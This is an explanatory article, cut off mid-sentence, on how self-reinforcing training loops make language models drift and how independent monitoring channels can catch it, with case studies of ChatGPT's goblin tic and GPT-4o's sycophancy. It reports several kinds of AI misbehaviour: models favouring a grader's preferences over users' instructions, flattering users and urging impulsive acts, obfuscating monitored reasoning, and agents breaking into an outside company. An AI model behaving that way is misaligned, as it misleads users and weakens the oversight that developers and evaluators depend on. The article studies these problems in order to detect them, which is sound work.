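# Independent monitoring channels as checks on self-reinforcing training loops

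## What is a self-reinforcing training loop, and what would count as watching it from outside?

A training loop is the cycle in which a machine-learning model produces outputs, a signal scores or selects them, and developers use the result to update the model or train its successor. The loop is self-reinforcing when a trait, once the signal favours it, becomes more common in the data or the scores that shape the next round. The trait may be harmless, such as a pet word, or serious, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. Developers mostly follow such a loop with measures taken from inside it, such as the reward, user ratings, and the tests they tuned the model to pass. An independent monitoring channel lets a person observe the model from outside the loop, in one of several senses of "outside", and notice changes that those measures miss.

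### How developers change a model after pretraining

In pretraining, developers adjust a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The resulting language model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it follow instructions, reason and behave acceptably. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by where the training text comes from. In off-policy learning, the text comes from outside the current model, such as demonstrations by people, solutions from a stronger model or saved outputs of an earlier version. In on-policy learning, the current model writes the text, and developers update the model using feedback on that text.

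OpenAI updates ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

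A grader is the model, program or person whose score becomes the reward. It can be a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code, a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, or a second language model that reads each answer against written instructions. Developers usually combine several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. It notes that the relative weights also affect the outcome. In April 2025, it released an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering.

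### Three routes by which a loop closes

The most direct self-reinforcing loop runs through the reward. On-policy learning can only score what the model writes, so a phrase that already appears often has more chances to earn reward, and if the grader scores it even slightly higher, the next batch contains more of it. What the grader rewards may not be what its designers wanted. Goodhart's law describes the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for covert misbehaviour, reports a similar pattern from joint work with OpenAI: as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions and over what OpenAI's leadership has said it wants.

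A loop can also close through the training data, when developers train a model on text or images that an earlier model made. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user asks for a larger version of one, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. A later model trained on JourneyDB is therefore shaped by the users' preferences, though nobody computed a reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when users pick from very many candidates, *t* rounds of retraining on the picks give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/*t* for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty weakens with each round.

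This can happen without anyone picking outputs by hand. Quintin Pope, in an early research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, imagines a model that cleans its own training corpus by deleting "factually implausible" texts. If it starts with a mild prejudice against some group, it will rate favourable texts about that group as slightly less plausible and delete more of them, so its successor will train on a more prejudiced corpus. The reward and data routes can also combine. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reconstructs a case in which a reward for playful style and the reuse of rewarded outputs filled its models' writing with mentions of goblins.

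In the remaining route, a deployed model influences its users, who then supply the ratings and text from which developers build the next model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of *N* − 1 users and one language model who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements, consults the model, and treats its estimate as separate evidence. But the model formed that estimate from the users' opinions, so each user counts their own opinion twice, and the model then learns the users' inflated confidence. The outcome depends on (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ is the weight the model gives each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the model. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if this product is at most 1, but almost surely never does if it is greater. With a hundred users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1.

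The field evidence for this is weaker than the mathematics. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in users' messages to ChatGPT dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed down, though in some cases diversity rose over time. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new release changes a lot besides the training data, including who uses the product and for what, and those changes could also explain the drop.

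### A worked example

Suppose one answer in a thousand opens by praising the user's question, and each round of training doubles the ratio of answers that do this to answers that don't. The share of answers that open with praise rises to 0.2% after one round, 3% after five and 20% after eight. After ten rounds the ratio is 0.001 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1, so about half of all answers open with praise, and after thirteen rounds 89% do.

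The doubling follows from a standard model of choice, which Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, use for the case where users' picks retrain the model. The model offers *K* candidates, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its reward. When *K* is large, retraining on the picks multiplies the share of each kind of output by

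*e*^reward ÷ (average of *e*^reward over all outputs).

A habit that earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more reward than its absence therefore doubles its odds each round. If *e*^reward is 1 for answers without praise and 2 for answers with it, the average over all answers rises from 1.001 at the start to 1.03 after five rounds and 1.51 after ten. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in any loop that trains only on its own selected outputs, the average of *e*^reward rises every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until no variance remains. A developer who plots the reward sees steady improvement, with the fastest gains as praise spreads to most answers.

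In real training, the speed depends heavily on details such as how many candidate answers users choose between. With two candidates instead of very many, the same preference multiplies the odds of a rare habit by 4/3 each round, and the habit takes about two dozen rounds to reach half of all answers. With four, the factor is 1.6 and the habit takes about fifteen rounds. Fresh data from outside matters more. Wei and colleagues show that training reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point if every round includes a large enough share of fixed reference data. In the praise example, if a fifth of each round's data comes from a reference set where praise stays at 0.1%, the habit still climbs to about 60%. If half does, it settles a little above 2%.

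*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same compounding in a trained image generator. Its training pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the simulated users liked aeroplanes best. Over successive rounds of retraining, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. This experiment used a small model and a single preference, whereas post-training a large language model involves many conflicting signals. The ten-round figure therefore illustrates how compounding works but can't be used to predict what will happen in any particular product.

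### Drift and the fixed reference

Drift is an unintended change in a model's behaviour relative to a fixed reference. Developers intend most of the changes they make, so change alone is no cause for alarm. The reference has to stay fixed because small changes can add up to a large one unnoticed. In the example, a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees a difference of one answer in a thousand after the first round, but the tenth-round model praises users five hundred times as often as the original.

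Reinforcement learning has long had a safeguard roughly like this. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that the usual recipe for learning from human feedback subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from a reference model. Developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help learning. Penalties have since returned with models that use tools, but these limit the distance from the sampling distribution, meaning the version of the model that generated the training samples. This keeps each step short but does much less to limit the total distance, because the point of comparison moves with the model.

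Users' preferences can be a moving reference too. Wei and colleagues model users whose tastes shift towards whatever the AI model produces. Without reference data, the system can settle on any single item that starts with a large enough advantage. Users' preferences then match that item exactly and the reward is at its maximum, whichever item it is, so a satisfaction survey at the end could not tell the outcomes apart.

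In practice, a fixed reference can be something as ordinary as an unchanging dataset or an earlier model. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict the same held-out snapshot of company code. The error score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 at a recent milestone, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The score tracks capability, not flattery, but using the same snapshot makes the generations comparable. To detect changes in conduct, Pope proposed sampling many conversations from a fine-tuned model and its precursor, grouping them by content, and looking for groups that come mostly from one model. If 90% of the "positive statements about geese" come from the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning has probably made it more positive about geese. Researchers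 can find such a change without choosing the topic in advance.

### What makes a channel independent

A monitoring channel is the whole path from the observed behaviour to a person with the authority to act on it. It includes the data, the monitor that checks them (a model, a program or a person), a record of the monitor's findings, and the report to that person. If nobody opens the alerts, the channel fails even when the classifier is accurate. Two error rates matter for the monitor itself. The miss rate is the share of bad cases it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags.

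Such a channel can be independent of the loop in three senses, and any one of them can hold without the other two.

Causal separation means that the channel's readings do not influence what developers train the model towards. For example, a team inside the company could score a private set of conversations every week and hide the scores from everyone who works on training. This channel would be causally separate, but the team might still report to the head of training and use the same grader that supplies the reward. If that grader overrates praise, the weekly scores will too.

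A channel is statistically independent if its mistakes are no more likely when the loop's own measures, or another monitor, are mistaken. For example, a simple program that counts answers opening with a compliment will miss unusual compliments and flag some quotations, but these errors are unrelated to the grader's. If the company then subtracts the count from the reward, the errors may still be unrelated, at least at first, but the program is no longer causally separate from the loop. It was also never independent of the company, which owns it.

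A monitoring channel is institutionally independent when the people who run it do not depend on the model's developer for pay, access or permission to speak. A charity that has its own money, gets the model on the open market and publishes what it likes is independent in this sense. But it has no other kind of independence if it scores answers with a copy of the developer's grader and the developer then trains the next model to do well on the published score.

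Losing one kind of independence can also weaken another. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users start with measurements whose errors are unrelated, but they lose that advantage because their opinions are repeatedly fed back to them.

Actual arrangements tend to be partial in all three respects. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but finds that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its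 work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, and that their main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. This may well produce better models, but it also raises a question of causal separation, because it brings the readings close to the training they describe.

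### The candidate channels

The channels differ in what they monitor and in how the training loop can influence them. One monitors the chain of thought (CoT), the text a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem before answering or acting.

| Channel | What it reads | Where the loop can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | What happened afterwards: whether the code ran, whether the customer's problem went away | Developers may reward the same outcomes, and a model can learn to produce the record without the result |
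| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | A grader may read it during training; other changes in training may alter how much it reveals |
| Model internals | Activations, the numerical states of the network while it works | Training can shift the patterns a detector relies on, and developers can put the detector in the reward |
| Held-out tests | Answers to a fixed set of questions kept out of training | Questions can slip into the training data; developers may choose models by their scores |
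| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with a candidate model | Testers grow used to the model's manner, and their judgements may become training data |
| User complaints | What people report about the deployed model | Tastes shift with exposure, and user feedback may already be part of the reward |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer opens to them: models, training data, logs, staff | Findings may return to training as fixes |

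Some of these channels are much closer to the source of a model's behaviour than others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to read, and researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training could reduce it. The worst case is obfuscation, where the monitored signal starts to look better but the behaviour it should reveal remains. Developers have begun to combine sources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes classifiers that read activations, used alongside automated investigators that follow reasoning and tool use.

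Timing also matters, because outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and has an interest in that conclusion, but testing only the finished model is still too late to give warning of what the model does during development.

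The right-hand column of the table mixes two kinds of contact. A leak is any route, intended or not, by which a channel's readings come to influence training, as when test questions turn up in a fine-tuning set. Selection is the use of a monitor's result to decide which finished model or training recipe to keep, without putting that result in the reward. For example, a developer might train ten candidates and release the one that flatters least on a held-out test. The test played no part in the reward, but it helped decide which model was released, and if the next generation starts from that model, the test has helped shape that generation too.

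## Why do a loop's own measurements miss its drift?

OpenAI has published accounts of two drifts in ChatGPT that its routine measures missed. One was the goblin habit, which built up over several models, and the other was the flattery of the April 2025 update. In both cases, people who read the model's answers sensed a problem.

### Goblins from the "Nerdy" personality

ChatGPT users can choose a personality for the model, and until March 2026 one of the choices was "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's messages, told the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and to use language playfully. OpenAI trained this style with a separate reward signal that applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

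The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. Both words were rare, and OpenAI says the level did not look especially alarming at the time.

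After GPT-5.4 came out a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers without them. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, when about half would be expected if the words made no difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other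 ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. But the effect on training is similar either way, because the update makes the whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin".

This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Its explanation is a loop of five steps. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The tic then appears more often in the answers the model writes during training. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them produces the tic even more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons,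 trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added a line to the prompt to suppress the mentions.

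A chart of the Nerdy reward could not have revealed the goblin habit, because mentioning goblins tended to raise the reward. Overall quality scores would not have helped much either, because only one in forty answers was Nerdy and a stray mention of a goblin does little harm to an answer. OpenAI contrasts the habit with ordinary bugs, which show up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training metric and point back to a specific change.

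A grader also scores one answer at a time. One goblin metaphor may be fine, but the problem is how often it recurs, which can't be determined from a single answer. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Identifying one therefore requires observing it repeatedly, either across comparable contexts or within a long conversation.

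Counting the word "goblin" in live traffic and comparing the count with its earlier level did work, because the count's errors were unrelated to the reward's. But someone had to choose the word first, and a researcher chose it after happening to come across a few mentions of goblins.

Outsiders could have made the same count. Arena, a site where the public compares different models' answers, had traffic from successive GPT models running without OpenAI's anti-goblin instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena confirming the pattern, with a plot of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" across GPT models. Arena posted this only after a user's post about the behaviour had spread on Twitter. On 28 April 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out the new line in the Codex prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it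 nerdy* reproduces his post. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Arena had the data, but apparently had no reason to search it for goblins until someone else mentioned them.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The Nerdy reward directly affected a small part of ChatGPT. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a more serious problem, because the feedback OpenAI used to judge whether people liked the product was biased.

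OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then merging them into one model. The changes in the April update included the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as others meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

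*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. A candidate known inside the company as HH clearly won. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

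The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, published a week after the launch, that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding.

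OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B tests had liked the model. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not acceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

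| Measure | Result before launch | Relation to the thumbs-up reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Separate questions, but no dedicated test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidates | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests | Users preferred HH and returned more often | Included the same thumbs-up clicks, from the same kind of people |
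| Hands-on testing by staff | "Slightly off" | Staff judged the model against OpenAI's written principles and their own taste |

The offline tests and the A/B tests failed for different reasons. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy, a gap developers can fill once they know about it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI added one to its launch process after the rollback.

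The A/B tests measured the relevant behaviour, but with the same bias as the reward. Suppose a user's rating equals the usefulness of an answer plus half a point for every point of flattery. An update that removes one point of usefulness and adds four points of flattery will raise ratings by one point. An A/B test that relies on the same ratings will show the same gain. A larger test will measure that gain more precisely, but it won't correct the bias, because every added rating also counts flattery.

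People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so return visits may not be a separate check, even though they record what people do instead of what they click. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who were already struggling may have used it more, but either way, frequent use was not good evidence that the product was helping its users.

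A brief test also provides little evidence of how a model's habit affects users over weeks. OpenAI's first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys the first compliment may, after many more, grow tired of them or start to believe them.

Users approved of HH in the A/B tests and then forced its withdrawal. Both could happen because an A/B test averages over everyone, and a single unhappy person can still complain. The objections came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, and most users could have gone on liking the model while a minority correctly complained about it. People could also compare examples in public, which made the pattern easier to see than in any one conversation.

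The rollback shows why the reference has to be fixed. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Compared with GG, HH was a sudden change for the worse. A comparison with the version before GG would have shown that the drift had started at least one update earlier.

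There were also signs in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded some and asked colleagues to look into them. OpenAI was then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how much of the harm came from flattery. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even many more such cases would barely have changed an average satisfaction score.

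### When repeated training amplifies a trait

The company's own reconstructions can't show how often a trait reinforces itself in this way. Researchers have started to test this directly by training models on their own output over many rounds, and traits usually don't grow.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means having no further effect when repeated), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on a small set of examples displaying one of seven traits. These included sycophancy, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism called "lucky" and a mystical, effusive tone called "bliss". Each resulting seed model answered open-ended prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. The new model wrote the answers for the next cycle, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's trait from 1 to 100, using 12 questions per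 trait. A run counted as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

Most runs stayed flat or decayed, and in the exceptions, small changes could stop the growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait held roughly steady, and in another set of runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers then repeated settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. The trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when the seed model was retrained too.

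Roe and colleagues also had models write standalone documents, to imitate how AI-written text on the web can end up in later training data. The trait grew in 12 of 270 such runs.

In the earlier praise example, the habit doubled each round because users preferred it. When a model only imitates its predecessor, no such preference amplifies its traits. With only 30 examples per cycle, those traits can rise or fall by chance, and each copy tends to lose something from the one before.

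Roe and colleagues added a simulated user preference that always favoured the newest model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model instead of starting afresh. Under these conditions, the lucky and bliss traits grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment, here meaning recklessly bad advice, grew very little.

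When the researchers restarted every cycle from the original model, most of this growth disappeared. In the one setting where the trait still grew, it stopped rising after the second cycle. The researchers also kept training one model on its own documents without any preference pairs and found no significant amplification, so continuing from the previous model is not enough to cause growth by itself. The danger seems to come from combining a preference that acts in every round with a model that carries the result forward.

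That combination resembles ordinary product development, in which a company repeatedly updates a model on what its users prefer. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for this kind of growth. Their result also suggests that, in the goblin case, reusing old answers as fine-tuning examples probably carried the tic from one model to the next, while the reward was the main reason it became more common. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects.

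A general measure of quality would have caught only some of the amplified runs. In supervised fine-tuning, amplification usually came with a loss of coherence. One "lucky" model ended up repeating emojis associated with good luck, which any developer would notice. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent. The deterrent was weaker in continual DPO, where coherence scores mostly stayed fairly high, although the answers shrank into short sentences. It was also weak in the few supervised runs that amplified sycophancy, where the models wrote fluent, repetitive praise for people who planned to stop taking their medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A coherence score is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy, the trait that caused problems in GPT-4o. Even a test for the specific trait may show little at first, because trait scores stayed very close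 to the original model's in the early cycles of continual DPO.

### Losses that an average hides

Training a model on its own text can also erode its abilities, and some measures show the loss more clearly than others. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2, a family of capable open models with public training data. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pretraining on that text.

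When the version with 7 billion parameters trained on text it had written without a prompt, its average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and finally 58.6. The 13-billion-parameter version's average fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The smaller model barely changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (59.8 to 59.4), but dropped from 29.0 to 26.0 on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall. A developer who tracked only MMLU would have seen almost no decline. In a control run, the smaller model trained instead on a billion tokens from the original developers' second-stage training data. Its average rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 after a billion tokens of its own text, so the training procedure did not cause the decline.

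The researchers also tried letting the model filter its own data using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The model generated three times as much text as needed, and the researchers kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the same model. After one round, the average test scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, none of which improved on the starting model. All three filtered versions also predicted the original corpus slightly worse than the unfiltered version did. The model's own perplexity scores gave little help in finding what was wrong with its text.

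An outside comparison gave a much clearer signal. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose the better training material between samples of the generated text and samples from the original corpus. When the smaller model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the original 86% of the time in the first round, 91% in the second and 98% in the third. This showed the text getting worse every round, whereas a fall of 1.3 points in an average test score is easy to dismiss. The two figures measure different things, since poor text need not mean an equally poor model. GPT-4o is also a language model, so its judgements may share some of OLMo-2's faults.

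An outside measure can also capture the wrong property. Nakamura and colleagues used a separate model, outside the loop, to score how varied the generated text was, and found no consistent relationship between variety and test performance.

Mixing human data into training can change both the size and the direction of drift. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on tweets, Reddit posts or Wikipedia paragraphs. In each of 20 generations, a model wrote new texts, the researchers added these and fresh human texts to a growing pool, and they trained a new model on a sample from the pool. With one collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of each generation's new text came from the model. The declines grew as this share rose to about a half, then levelled off.

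Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each to find out which features of the human text mattered. Losses were greater for text with a varied vocabulary and generally smaller for text with more varied meanings or higher quality. These are correlations between clusters, so some unmeasured feature could explain part of them.

The researchers then trained on all three kinds of text at once. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed from one kind of text to another, such as the effect of the Reddit data's properties on the quality of generated Wikipedia paragraphs. So drift can stay local, as the goblins mostly did at first, and a test that uses one kind of text may reveal little about the others.

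Bias grew in some cases and shrank or reversed in others. Kovač and colleagues made five mixtures of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. A strong lean in either direction weakened over the generations, while a moderate left-wing lean grew stronger and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. One reading is that repeated training pulled every mixture towards a point slightly left of neutral, so whether the bias grew depended on which side of that point the data started. A developer who watches only for growth in the original bias would miss the reversal.

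The average political lean could also hide a large change. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme tweets on both sides became rarer, while the shares of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. If neutral tweets replace equal numbers of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing ones, the average doesn't change.

These experiments are much simpler than commercial training. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and single-turn conversations, Nakamura and colleagues trained without a reward, and Kovač and colleagues left out the people who might stop using a bad model. The results still count against the idea that any bias keeps growing once a model trains on its own text. There is more reason to worry when a preference favours the same trait in every round, which is also when the developer's main score is most likely to favour that trait.

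### Late catches and unknown misses

The goblins and the flattery both came to light late. About four months passed between OpenAI's first count of goblins and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 started training before anyone understood the cause. Testers warned OpenAI about GPT-4o before the launch, and the strange emails came a month earlier, yet OpenAI acted only when users complained in public. A channel can therefore detect drift in time and still fail to prevent it if nobody with the authority to stop a launch is convinced.

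Many of the people who noticed the drift worked for OpenAI, including the safety researcher, the Model Behavior team and the employees testing Codex. Their observations were useful because they did not depend on the reward or on the average user's clicks. The two cases are therefore good evidence that statistical independence helps in spotting drift, but weaker evidence about the value of institutional independence. Most of what the public knows about them also comes from OpenAI, although Arena's plot and the employees who spoke to the New York Times support important parts of the company's accounts.

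Two known cases aren't enough to estimate how often such observers catch drift, because drift that nobody caught isn't on record. Overuse of the word "goblin" is about as easy to spot as drift can be, since the word is odd, every user can see it and a program can count it. Flattery is also visible to users. But users might never notice a pattern if a model became slightly too confident about drug doses, or skipped a check more often when writing code.

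The false-alarm rate is also unknown. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it doesn't report how often expert testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. Testers who disliked every update would also have been right about this one. OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision and has promised to give such judgements more weight. That seems reasonable, but one correct hunch is weak evidence that the next will be reliable.

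OpenAI could probably have caught the sycophancy with a good test of its own, without needing the testers' intuition. But a developer can write a test only for a problem that somebody has thought of. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to broaden its other evaluations. Six months later it still released GPT-5.1 with a tendency to mention goblins.

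## How much drift can an outside channel detect?

A monitoring channel outside the training loop can detect drift only if the drift changes something the channel measures, someone keeps a fixed reference to compare the measurements with, and the sample is large enough to distinguish the change from chance.

### What the channel reads

Suppose a model starts cutting corners in its reasoning but still gives the same answers. A channel that reads only the answers cannot detect this, no matter who runs it or how many answers it covers. An alarm rule depends on the readings, so if two models produce the same readings equally often, the rule raises alarms equally often for both, and its detection rate is no better than its false-alarm rate. Santos-Grueiro (2026) states formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no decision rule can separate models whose observable results have identical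 distributions, even if the models behave differently elsewhere.

A similar limit applies when the readings differ only slightly. If a bad habit rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers and nothing else changes, no rule applied to one answer can have a detection rate more than 0.1 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. With *n* independent answers, the gap can be at most *n* times as large, or 10 points for 100 answers.

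A channel can also lose information by averaging too early. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of open models on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. But among the questions that weren't too easy or too hard to show a change, accuracy reliably rose on 34% and reliably fell on 28%. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes and falsely flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

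Some readings are much more sensitive than others. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's most likely first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They save 50 responses to each of five such prompts and later compare them with three new responses to each. When they deliberately altered open models, the method rated an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, and about 87% of the time when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

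Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of the changes matched a supplier's public changelog. The method can't show whether a change is harmful, and hardware changes can also alter the responses. But an outsider can use it to decide when a larger test is worth running.

### How many answers it takes

If a channel covers *n* independent answers and none is bad, the true rate of bad answers, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of *n* clean answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*, so 300 clean answers are still consistent with a rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

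Sampling where a habit is most likely to appear can greatly reduce the number of answers that need to be read. One in forty of ChatGPT's answers came from its Nerdy personality. If a habit appeared in 4% of those answers and nowhere else, it would appear in 0.1% of all answers. A random sample of all answers would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, while a sample of Nerdy answers would need only 75.

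Detecting a change in a rate takes more data than finding a single case. A channel that compares equal samples from two models needs roughly

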